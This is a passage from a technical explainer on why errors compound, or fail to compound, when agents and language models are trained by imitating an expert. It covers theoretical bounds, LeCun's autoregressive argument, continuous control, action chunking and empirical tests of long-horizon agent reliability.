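Ross and colleagues used $u$ to prove a different bound. Start with a run in which the expert makes all the decisions. Hand the first decision to the copy, then the first two, and so on until the copy makes all of them. Each change replaces one expert decision with one of the copy's, in a situation that the copy itself has reached, and leaves the expert in charge afterwards. It therefore costs at most $u$ when the copy makes a mistake and nothing otherwise. Adding up the $H$ changes gives

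$$J(\pi^{E}) - J(\pi) \;\leq\; u\,e'H$$

where $e'$ is the copy's average error rate in the situations it reaches itself. At $e' = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the loss is at most 1 if $u$ is 1, and at most 5 if $u$ is 5. If $u$ grows in proportion to $H$, the bound is quadratic again.

An expert's ability to recover from mistakes helps only if the copy learns it too. SFT doesn't ensure this, because it lowers $e$, the error rate in the expert's situations, rather than $e'$, the rate in the copy's own. Suppose that in the three-state example one correct action in C leads straight back to B, and that a step adds 1 to the loss only if the copy acts wrongly. An expert could recover at once, so $u$ is 1, but the copy still doesn't take that action. With probability $eH$ it gets every step wrong, so $e'$ is $eH$. The new bound gives $1 \times eH \times H = eH^2$, the same loss as before.

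Demonstrations can sometimes teach the copy to recover from mistakes. Spencer and colleagues show that if the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so that the copy visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, the loss from plain cloning is at most the smaller of $CueH$ and $eH^2$. With $C = 3$, $u = 5$, $e = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the limit falls from 100 to 15. If the recorded expert never strays, $C$ becomes infinite as soon as the copy does. Pomerleau's shifted camera images addressed this problem.

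Bagnell also suggests thinking of the horizon $H$ as the length of time over which one mistake can spread, rather than as the number of decisions. An agent that answers 500 unrelated emails makes thousands of decisions, but a mistake in one email usually affects only that email.

### LeCun's argument about generated text

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used the all-or-nothing calculation to argue that today's language models are "doomed". These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun concluded that such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

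In posts collected on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun adds that training can make $e$ smaller but can't remove the problem. RL from human feedback, for example, may lower $e$, but the model still writes token by token. If the argument is sound, it applies to RL as much as to SFT.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its two assumptions, that errors are independent and that the model can never correct them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun conceded independence was a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself as it writes.

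The estimate changes a good deal if errors are not independent. Suppose a model never makes an error on half of its tasks and has an error rate of 2 percent per token on the other half. Its average error rate is 1 percent, but it gets 57 percent of its 100-token answers right, instead of the 37 percent expected if errors were independent. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) also finds that reliability falls as a model generates text, but at a rate that depends on how strongly the output tokens are correlated.

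The assumption that errors are permanent matters more. With an error rate of 1 percent per token and no corrections, only 37 percent of texts are still on track after 100 tokens. If each later token has a 20 percent chance of correcting an error, the share levels off at about 95 percent, however long the text gets. In the comments on *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one reader argues that models that reason in writing often reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up.

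That refutes the claim that long texts must fail, but it doesn't show that models correct themselves often enough to succeed on any given task. It also means that $e$ in LeCun's formula has to be the rate of errors that the model never repairs, not the share of wrong tokens. In the software-repair runs of about 131,000 tokens mentioned earlier, an agent that succeeds half the time makes an unrepaired error about once in 190,000 tokens, even if it writes many wrong tokens that it later repairs.

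Another commenter defends LeCun with an argument closer to Ross and Bagnell's. If a model's probabilities differ at all from those of human writers, its text becomes exponentially less likely as a piece of human writing the longer it gets. The model therefore ends up continuing texts unlike any in its training data. A third participant replies that almost any two processes diverge this way over enough steps, just as a person's next thousand decisions are unlike anybody else's, and that an unlikely text can still make sense.

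The commenter who defended LeCun later withdrew the strong claim that language models are doomed. The commenter's narrower claim was that models should be able to keep writing grammatically indefinitely, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct sentences. They should have more trouble with scientific papers, whose authors correct their mistakes before anyone else sees them. Developers create the same problem for an agent if they keep only demonstrations without mistakes, because they remove the ones in which the expert makes a mistake and recovers.

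## Checking the assumptions: when errors stay small and when they grow faster

The quadratic bound describes a worst case, and the loss on many tasks is far below it. If an agent trained by imitation does badly on long tasks, a developer can check three things before concluding that imitation is the cause: whether the network can represent the expert's policy, whether the expert makes random choices that affect the result, and whether the actions are discrete, such as words, or continuous, such as the force on a joint. Depending on these conditions, the loss may not grow with the horizon at all, or it may grow exponentially.

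### What no learner can avoid

On the hard tasks that Rajaraman and colleagues constructed, every learner loses an amount of order $|S|H^2/n$, with $|S|$ states and $n$ demonstrations. They also proved that behavior cloning loses at most this order on any task if the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. In the worst case, no other method beats cloning by more than a constant factor, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do during its own runs.

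The hard tasks contain states that are missing from the demonstrations. In these states the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where any action leads, so it can only guess. The problem is easier if the learner is given an exact model of where actions lead, even without rewards. For this setting, Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm that copies the expert in the states the demonstrations cover and, elsewhere, searches for a policy whose runs statistically resemble the expert's. Its loss is at most of order $|S|H^{3/2}/n$, which at 100 steps is a tenth of the general limit, ignoring constants.

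These results allow the expert to follow a separate rule at every step. The shopkeeper could order bread on day 40 by a rule unrelated to the one for day 39, so the learner would have to learn 90 rules, each from only $n$ examples. A neural network normally uses the same weights at every step, so what it learns from day 39 also helps on day 40.

### When the network can represent the expert

Foster and colleagues worked out how much difference this sharing makes. They assume that the expert is deterministic and that the network can represent its policy exactly, which theorists call the realizable case. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the network can represent, $|\Pi|$ the number of them, and $R$ the range of the total reward, so that every run earns between 0 and $R$. If training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ with the lowest log loss on $n$ demonstrations, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

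$$J(\pi^{E}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon $H$ does not appear explicitly in this formula, but it can affect $R$ and $|\Pi|$. $R$ is 1 for any task length if the agent gets a single score between 0 and 1 at the end, and $H$ if it can earn up to 1 at every step. The term $\log|\Pi|$ is roughly the amount of information needed to identify one policy. It need not grow with $H$ if all steps share the same weights, but it grows in proportion to $H$ if each step has its own rule. This gives four cases, where $\Pi_h$ is the set of rules available for a single step.

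| | Steps share parameters | Each step has its own rule |
|---|---|---|
| One score per run ($R$ fixed) | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $HR\log\lvert\Pi_h\rvert/n$ |
| Reward at every step ($R=H$) | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H^2\log\lvert\Pi_h\rvert/n$ |

The quadratic result of Rajaraman and colleagues is at the bottom right. A language-model agent graded pass or fail at the end of a task belongs at the top left, where the horizon has no effect. For example, if a learner chooses among a million policies using 1,000 demonstrations, then with 95 percent confidence its success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, whether a run takes 10 steps or 10,000.

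Real networks can represent far more than a million policies. If we count every setting of a billion 16-bit weights as a policy, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 11 billion, and the bound is useless for any realistic number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues extend the bound to infinite sets of policies using finer measures of complexity. The theorem helps us understand how the loss changes with the horizon, but it doesn't predict how large a particular language model's loss will be.

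### Counting flawed runs instead of flawed steps

The proof compares whole trajectories. The copy chooses an action in each situation the expert encounters during a run, and $\rho$ is the probability that the copy disagrees with the expert at least once.

1. If the copy never disagrees, it earns what the expert earns. Otherwise it loses at most $R$. The expected loss is therefore at most $R\rho$.
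2. The value of $\rho$ is the same if the run comes from the copy and the expert does the checking, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. An error rate measured on the expert's runs therefore also holds for the copy's runs, with no penalty for distribution shift.
3. The log-probabilities of the single actions add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so SFT makes entire expert runs more probable. Standard results on this kind of training show that the copy's distribution over runs approaches the expert's at a rate of $\log|\Pi|/n$. This forces $\rho$ down at the same rate.

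The third step uses the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions. This distance is at least $\rho/4$, and training brings it below $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Combining these bounds gives the factor of 8 in the theorem.

The older analysis combined two worst cases that can't happen together in this setting. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step can earn up to 1, and the copy disagrees with the expert in 1 percent of runs. By the first step of the proof, the copy loses at most 1 on average. If each flawed run contains a single mistake, the error rate per step is $e = 0.0001$, and the quadratic bound $eH^2$ is also 1. If the copy gets every step of the flawed runs wrong, $e$ is 0.01 and the quadratic bound is 100, but the average loss still can't exceed 1 because the mistakes are all in the same 1 percent of runs.

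In Ross and Bagnell's three-state example, the copy with an error rate of 1 percent over 100 steps disagrees with the expert in every run. Such a copy can exist, but enough demonstrations and a low log loss rule it out.

Training never finds the exact minimum. If the copy's log loss is above the minimum by $\varepsilon$ per run, the bound rises by an amount of order $R\varepsilon$. Developers usually look at the average loss per token, which can make a large excess per run look negligible. An excess of 0.0001 per token adds up to 10 over a run in which the agent writes 100,000 tokens, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

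### What questions to the expert can add

When the expert is realizable and weights are shared, letting the learner query the expert brings no general improvement. Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which an expert can recover from any mistake, losing at most 1. Every learner still loses on the order of $H/n$, even if it can ask the expert for the right action in situations it has reached itself. With so few demonstrations relative to the length of the task, the learner sometimes hasn't found out which of the two policies the expert follows.

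Asking the expert questions can help in particular tasks. If each step has its own rule, asking questions replaces $R$ in the bound with the recoverability $u$, which may be much smaller. Foster and colleagues also give an example in which a learner can discover the expert's policy from one state that the expert never visits. A learner that deliberately goes there succeeds after a handful of runs, while cloning never gets the information. They call the example somewhat contrived, but expect interaction to help in practice for reasons the theory hasn't yet captured.

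### Experts who act at random

Many experts don't do the same thing every time. A language model that produces demonstrations usually samples its words, and two human programmers will fix the same bug differently. The loss then has an additional term, and up to constants the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}} \;+\; R\log n\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the expected sum, over all steps, of the squared advantages of the expert's actions. It measures how much the expert's random choices affect the result, not how random they are. A shopkeeper who picks at random between two brands of milk that sell equally well adds nothing to $\sigma^2$. A shopkeeper who flips a coin before each hot weekend to decide whether to order ice cream adds a lot, because ordering has an advantage of plus 100 euros and not ordering has an advantage of minus 100.

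Halving the bound takes twice as many demonstrations with a deterministic expert, and about four times as many with a random expert whose choices matter. The horizon still has no effect if there is one score per run, since $\sigma$ is never larger than $R$. With reward at every step, $\sigma$ can be as large as $H$. For a fixed set of demonstrations, the loss then grows only in proportion to $H$, so the errors don't compound. But keeping the total loss below a fixed amount takes a number of demonstrations that grows with $H^2$. Foster and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid this in general, even by asking the expert questions. If no single choice can change the expected total by more than a constant, the number grows only in proportion to $H$.

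### Experiments with longer and longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by cloning experts at horizons from 50 to 500 steps. Their tests included Walker2d, where the task is to make a simulated two-legged figure walk by controlling its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari game where the player shoots at enemies. The experts were networks trained with RL. Each copy started from random weights but had the same architecture as its expert, which made the expert realizable.

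They scaled the rewards so that the expert earned about 1 at every horizon. A total loss proportional to $H$ therefore appears as a flat line, while a compounding loss appears as a rising one. For Walker2d, the line was roughly flat. For BeamRider, the copies did slightly better at longer horizons, possibly because a longer demonstration contains more examples.

In another experiment, a small version of GPT-2 had to complete a string of brackets by closing every open bracket in the right order. With a fixed number of demonstrations, its loss rose with the length of the string. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex policy, and therefore a larger $\log|\Pi|$, rather than to compounding errors. As evidence, they show that the size of the expert's weights also grew with the length of the string. In a simple driving task, both the weights and the loss grew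 only mildly. The explanation is plausible but not established, because the size of the weights is only a rough proxy for complexity.

The same difficulty arises with real agents. A software repair that takes 100 turns is usually more complicated than one that takes 10, and an agent may do worse on it for that reason alone.

### When the network cannot represent the expert

A small student is often misspecified, because it can't represent the policy of a much larger teacher. Suppose the student's best policy makes a mistake on a share $e$ of the expert's steps. More demonstrations can't lower that share. Foster and colleagues note that the loss can then be of order $eRH$ again, or $eH^2$ with reward at every step.

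Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, compared realizable and misspecified experts in language models. They trained a model with RL and used the result as the expert. They then trained the original model separately with SFT on the expert's answers and with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the expert scores them. The expert was realizable because it had the same architecture and starting weights as the student.

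They did this for three kinds of mathematical problem. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value, for example $8 \times 3 \times (2-1) = 24$. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and DeepScaleR is a training set of harder mathematics. On all three, the student trained by SFT matched the expert. On-policy distillation reached no higher accuracy and was no faster.

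For two of the tasks, they also tried SFT on answers from outside the student's class. The Countdown students learned from ready-made correct solutions, and the GSM8K students learned from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves more than 95 percent of the problems. Both groups of students fell well short of their experts. The Countdown students also did much worse on problems with larger numbers than those in training. The GSM8K students lost more than 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with at most half a point for students of the realizable expert. The same SFT procedure did well or badly depending on where the training answers came from, whereas other researchers have blamed SFT itself for poor generalization and forgetting.

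This is strong evidence against the claim that copying necessarily produces brittle habits. But the realizable expert was also very similar to the student before training, so the experiment doesn't separate what the student can represent from what it already assigns high probability. Each task involves one written answer, with no tools and no environment that responds. The expert in the successful runs also came from RL, so although SFT could pass on what was learned through RL, the experiment doesn't show that a developer could have skipped RL.

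### A failure with only one decision

Errors can compound only when there are at least two decisions. Zhang and colleagues showed that misspecification is a separate problem by proving that it can make copying fail even at a horizon of 1, where the whole answer counts as a single action.

Suppose there are three ways to answer each question: a shortcut, method A and method B. The shortcut is always correct, but only one of the two methods is, and which one varies by question. The expert takes the shortcut 99 percent of the time and uses the correct method the other 1 percent. The student can't take the shortcut. It could still score 100 percent by choosing the correct method for every question, but 99 percent of the demonstrations don't show which method that is.

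After 100 demonstrations of a question, there is still a 37 percent chance that the correct method has never appeared. The student then has to guess and is wrong half the time, so it fails on about 18 percent of questions even though the expert is perfect. In general, if the expert shows the useful answer once in $C$ times, any method of learning from $n$ demonstrations has a loss of at least order $C\log|\Pi|/n$, up to a maximum of order 1.

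A student that can submit its own answer needs far less data. It can try method A and ask what probability the expert assigns to that answer. The probability is 1 percent if A is correct and zero if it isn't, so one question is enough to find out.

A student doesn't always need to resemble its expert, however. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs. On AIME problems, the distributions of answer lengths differed by 30 percent, and the share of answers containing the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points. Accuracy differed by only 5.5 points, so much of what the smaller model failed to copy was style.

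The student's limitations matter only if they affect the reward. In a toy example from the same paper, an expert aims at the point $(-2, 2)$ with some random scatter and earns 1 whenever it lands on or above the horizontal axis. One student can move its aim only up and down, so it settles on $(0, 2)$ and earns 0.98 on average. Another can aim only at points whose two coordinates are equal. The closest such point to the expert's target is $(0, 0)$, where it earns 0.5 on average. Neither student can represent the expert, but only the second has to give up reward to come close.

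The choice of expert matters for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model from each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers. One teacher raised the model's average accuracy on AIME from 25.0 to 32.8 percent, the other only to 27.1 percent.

### Learning what actions are worth

If the expert's policy is too complicated for the learner to represent, the learner may still be able to represent how good each action is. Suppose the shopkeeper buys bread from one of two equally good bakers and chooses between them by a complicated rule based on the weather and the football results. A value function can give both bakers the same value, so it doesn't need to represent the rule that a copy of the shopkeeper's policy would have to reproduce.

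Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, built an algorithm called OVI on this idea. It works through the decisions in order, and the learner never sees a reward. For the first decision, the learner collects situations and asks the expert what to do in each. It then searches its set of value functions for the one that scores the expert's actions furthest above the learner's own, and shifts its policy toward the actions that this function scores highly. After many rounds, it moves on to the second decision, in the situations that its new policy reaches.

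They proved that OVI can match the expert's total reward whenever its set of value functions contains the expert's, no matter how complicated the expert's policy is. Long tasks can require many questions to the expert, since the number in the basic version can grow with the fifth power of $H$. Without access to the expert, a learner needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states in some tasks, even with two decisions and only two candidate value functions. A learner that matches the expert's total reward but not its actions reaches states that the recordings don't cover, because the expert never visited them.

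In four standard control tasks, Viano and colleagues trained learners with between 2 and 64 neurons per layer to imitate experts with 64. At full size, behavior cloning and DAgger, which asks an expert to label the situations the learner reaches, both did well. Both got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI did best across the sizes and still performed well at the smallest. DAgger trains on the learner's own situations, so distribution shift can't fully explain its decline. A developer with a very small student may therefore need to change what the student learns as well as the situations it learns from.

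### Continuous actions

A copy can choose the same word as the expert, but it will almost never choose exactly the same steering angle. If the expert turns the wheel by 3.14 degrees, a good copy might turn it by 3.15. The probability $\rho$ of at least one disagreement per run is then 1, and the argument about flawed runs only bounds the loss by $R$. The size of the errors and how the physical system responds to them now matter.

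Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small errors can grow exponentially even in systems that seem safe. In their main result, the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially fast. This holds when the system runs without control and when the expert controls it. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so it reacts similarly to similar states. If the copy's error on the expert's runs is $\varepsilon$, then in the worst case its error on its own runs is at least of order

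$$\min\{1.05^H\,\varepsilon,\ c\}$$

where $c$ is a ceiling that depends on how smooth the copy is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The state has two coordinates, and the relevant demonstrations show only how the expert handles the second. In the first system, a natural coupling between the coordinates keeps the first coordinate from drifting. The expert cancels this coupling and corrects the first coordinate directly. The copy learns from the demonstrations to cancel the coupling, but they don't show the correction.

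Suppose the copy responds to a small deviation $x$ in the first coordinate with an action $ax$. For one choice of the constants in the proof, every step multiplies the deviation by $1.5 + a$ in the first system and by $a - 0.875$ in the second. Setting $a$ to $-1.5$ removes the deviation at once in the first system but more than doubles its size at every step in the second. With the best compromise, $a = -0.3125$, the deviation still grows by 19 percent per step in both systems. At that rate, an error of 0.0001 grows to about 0.5 after 50 steps.

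The result covers every method that learns only from recordings of the expert, including offline RL, which trains on recorded rewards without trying new actions. Adding rewards to the data alone doesn't solve the problem, because the recordings still don't show how the system reacts to a deviation. The result assumes that the learned policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state and adds at most a fixed kind of random noise. For systems that are unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result, that the error can double at every step regardless of the policy or learning method.

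Several methods were also tested on a system of the kind used in the proof. As training continued, the policy trained by plain imitation made smaller errors on held-out demonstrations but larger errors in its own runs. Over long runs, random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system settles down when it isn't systematically disturbed.

These systems were specially constructed, so they don't show how common exponential growth is. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and the errors of its copies showed no sign of growing exponentially. The result doesn't carry over to text, because tokens are discrete and the worst case is the polynomial growth described earlier.

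### Acting in chunks and recording corrections

Robot developers often use action chunking, which means training a policy to predict several actions at once and carry them out before looking at the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, give an explanation for why it works that doesn't involve better planning.

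As a simplified example, suppose a system on its own shrinks any deviation by 10 percent per step, but each time the copy observes the state, its badly learned reaction enlarges the deviation by 30 percent. If it observes the state at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of $0.9 \times 1.3 = 1.17$ per step. If it observes the state once every 8 steps, the deviation is multiplied by $0.9^8 \times 1.3$, or about 0.56, over each 8 steps, so it shrinks toward zero.

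Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks, the copy's error on its own runs is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, whatever the horizon. The chunks need not be very long, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The guarantee requires the copy to carry out each chunk before replanning, so predicting 8 actions and replanning after the first isn't enough. In a simulation of a robot arm hanging up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate.

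Chunking relies on the system being stable without feedback, as many robot arms are when a low-level controller keeps them at the position the policy sets. It would work badly for an unstable task such as balancing a broomstick. It also delays the robot's response to anything unexpected.

For unstable systems, the demonstrations have to change. The same paper recommends adding small random disturbances to the expert's actions while recording the actions the expert intended. The disturbances push the system slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert gets back. Pomerleau had to calculate such corrections from geometry, whereas here the expert supplies them. The developer should keep some undisturbed runs in the data, because the disturbances shift the average path, and a copy trained only on disturbed runs can inherit that shift.

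This approach needs only one round of data collection. In a simulated running task, with large enough disturbances, it did about as well as methods that return to the expert repeatedly. In a humanoid task, it was more reliable than those methods, which sometimes did worse because their early policies behaved too badly to produce much useful data. Simchowitz and colleagues had already shown that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert stabilizes the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

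### What growth to expect

The table shows how the loss grows with the horizon for a fixed number of demonstrations. The rows for discrete actions assume that the policy's complexity doesn't grow with the task, except where each step has its own rule. For continuous actions, the table compares the copy's error on its own runs with its error on the demonstrations.

| Actions | Expert and learner | Reward or system | Expected growth |
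|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Realizable, shared weights | One score per run | None |
| Discrete | Realizable and deterministic, shared weights | Reward at every step | At most in proportion to $H$ |
| Discrete | Realizable but random, shared weights | Reward at every step | At most in proportion to $H$, but extra data help more slowly |
| Discrete | Realizable, separate rule for each step | Reward at every step | Up to $H^2$ |
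| Discrete | Not realizable, with error rate $e$ per step | Reward at every step | Up to $eH^2$, and more data can't remove it; failure is possible even at $H=1$ |
| Continuous | Smooth copy that reacts at every step, narrow demonstrations | Stable without control | Exponential in the worst case, up to a ceiling |
| Continuous | Copy that carries out long enough chunks | Stable without control | At most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations |
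| Continuous | Any learner with only the expert's normal runs | Unstable without control | Exponential in the worst case |
| Continuous | Smooth copy, widely spread demonstrations | Stable under the expert's control | No exponential growth |

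## Testing whether a trained agent's errors compound

In theory, errors can grow at very different rates, so a developer whose agent fails on long tasks has to test whether its errors compound. The simplest test needs only recordings and an expert to answer questions, while the most demanding one requires retraining the agent.

### Accuracy in the expert's situations and the agent's own

The developer first measures how often the agent disagrees with the expert on recordings kept out of training. This rate is the $e$ of the earlier bounds. The agent then does the task by itself, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the agent reaches. The rate of disagreement in these situations is $e'$.

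If distribution shift is the problem, $e$ should be low and $e'$ much higher. If the two are about equal, distribution shift isn't the problem, however badly the agent does on long tasks. If both are high, the agent never learned the expert's policy properly.

*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) reports this pattern for a game-playing model that imitates a teacher. The model chose the teacher's action 98.4 percent of the time in situations the teacher had reached but only 88.8 percent of the time in those it reached itself, so its error rate was seven times as high. Slow decisions as well as bad ones led the model into positions the teacher never reached. When the model took too long to decide, the game continued with its previous action.

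For language models, comparing probabilities is more informative than comparing single choices. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter student attempt 100 software tasks and measured how far its token probabilities diverged from its teacher's during these attempts. Over the course of SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 but then rose to 0.126, so further training on the teacher's runs made the student less like the teacher in its own runs.

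A high $e'$ doesn't prove that mistakes caused more mistakes. The agent's runs may be longer than the expert's, so the developer should compare the two error rates at the same step number. Some disagreements are also harmless, as in the drinks shop example, so it helps to record how much harm each one does.

### Success against task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the all-or-nothing formula $p^H$ around to find the task length at which the success rate falls to $s$:

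$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has an even chance of completing 693, so a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible.

A developer can measure $p$ on short tasks, use it to predict the success rate on longer ones, and compare the prediction with the agent's results. If the two match, there is no sign that errors compound, and all-or-nothing scoring is enough to explain the decline. If success falls faster than predicted, later steps are less reliable than early ones. If it falls more slowly, the agent may be correcting its mistakes, or its errors may be concentrated in a few tasks.

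Sinha and colleagues ran this comparison on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running sum. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. With a constant error rate, that would require an accuracy of about 95.5 percent or less per turn. The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell as the run went on, so the error rate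 wasn't constant. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, and the errors came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

A falling success curve alone doesn't show that the error rate is rising. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, points out that a constant error rate can produce a similar curve, and recommends measuring the error rate at each stage among runs that haven't yet gone wrong. Serval did this for Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning, on a ledger of 400 records. The model had to number each record, add two figures and flag any record it had seen before.

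The model never got the numbering wrong in 8,000 steps, but its error rate at spotting duplicates rose from 0.2 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second. The later duplicates were harder, though, because a record can't repeat after a gap of 300 steps until at least 300 steps have passed. For records that repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed no more in the second half than in the first. False alarms increased from 1 to 39, possibly because the model had more old records to confuse with new ones. An error rate can therefore rise during a run without earlier mistakes causing later ones.

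The comparison also needs precise measurements on short tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet completed 96.3 percent of the shortest embodied tasks and 25.9 percent of the next longer set. A constant error rate would explain the drop only if the longer tasks were about 36 times as long. But the first figure had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and if the true rate were that much lower, the longer tasks would only need to be about 13 times as long.

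The newest models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing programs that simulate chains of physical events. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short chains. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The weights were the same, so some of the decline must come from the software around the model rather than its training.

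The scoring method also affects the results. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on computer work, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24 percent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10 percent of tasks that take around two and a half hours. With partial credit, both models scored about 49 percent on the benchmark, which means they did part of the work correctly in many of the runs they failed.

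### Failure rates on real tasks

The research organization METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of this human time. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and doubling a task's length would square the probability of success.

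Ord's model fits reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent success rate on 59-minute tasks, and from this the model predicts an 80 percent success rate on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate for the 80 percent level was 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part ruins the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

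People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6 percent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. They may be better at correcting mistakes. Ord also noted that the curve combines people of different ability, which would also raise success on long tasks above the prediction.

In 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalyzed METR's data with a model in which the failure rate can change. If $T$ is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, the probability of success on a task of length $t$ is

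$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^{\kappa}}$$

With $\kappa = 1$ this is Ord's model. The failure rate rises during a task if $\kappa$ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and a value of about 0.37 for people. The table shows the effect of $\kappa$ when $T$ is one hour.

| Failure rate | 15-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task |
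|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ($\kappa = 1$) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Falling, as for some leading models ($\kappa = 0.6$) | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| Falling faster, as for people ($\kappa = 0.37$) | 66% | 50% | 31% |

Ord has since accepted that the failure rate probably isn't constant. How it varies remains uncertain, because METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's. The two curves give estimates that differ by a factor of about 20 for how long a task can be if the agent must succeed 99 percent of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

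If mistakes made further mistakes more likely, we might expect $\kappa$ to be above 1. A constant failure rate fits an agent that is equally reliable throughout a task but can't recover from mistakes, and a falling rate looks like evidence against compounding. But METR's data record whether each task succeeded, not when a run went wrong, so the "rate during a task" is estimated by comparing different tasks.

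That comparison can mislead if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of failing each hour on half of its tasks and a 90 percent chance on the other half. Its average failure rate is 50 percent in the first hour. Most runs that survive are on the easier tasks, so the average falls to 18 percent in the second hour, even though the agent hasn't become more reliable on any task. The average could also fall while errors compound within each run. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the related point that tasks of equal length aren't equally difficult.

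Neither analysis isolates the effect of SFT, because the agents in METR's data also differ in size, pretraining and RL. To attribute a difference in $\kappa$ to the training method, someone would have to train the same model both ways and test both versions on the same tasks.

### Planting errors in the history

A more direct test is to insert mistakes into the record of the agent's earlier turns, keep the record's length the same, and measure accuracy on the next turn. If accuracy falls as the share of mistakes rises, past mistakes are causing new ones. If accuracy is low even when the record contains no mistakes, the length of the text is a problem in itself.

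Sinha and colleagues found both effects in the running-sum task. At turn 100, after a history without errors, the models were less accurate than on the first turn. Their accuracy fell further as the history contained more wrong totals. The researchers call the second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a series of mistakes with another mistake.

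Larger models performed better over many turns, but they were still affected by earlier mistakes. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but got worse as the share of planted errors rose. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found the same two effects in long written answers. Making earlier statements wrong hurt performance more than correcting them helped.

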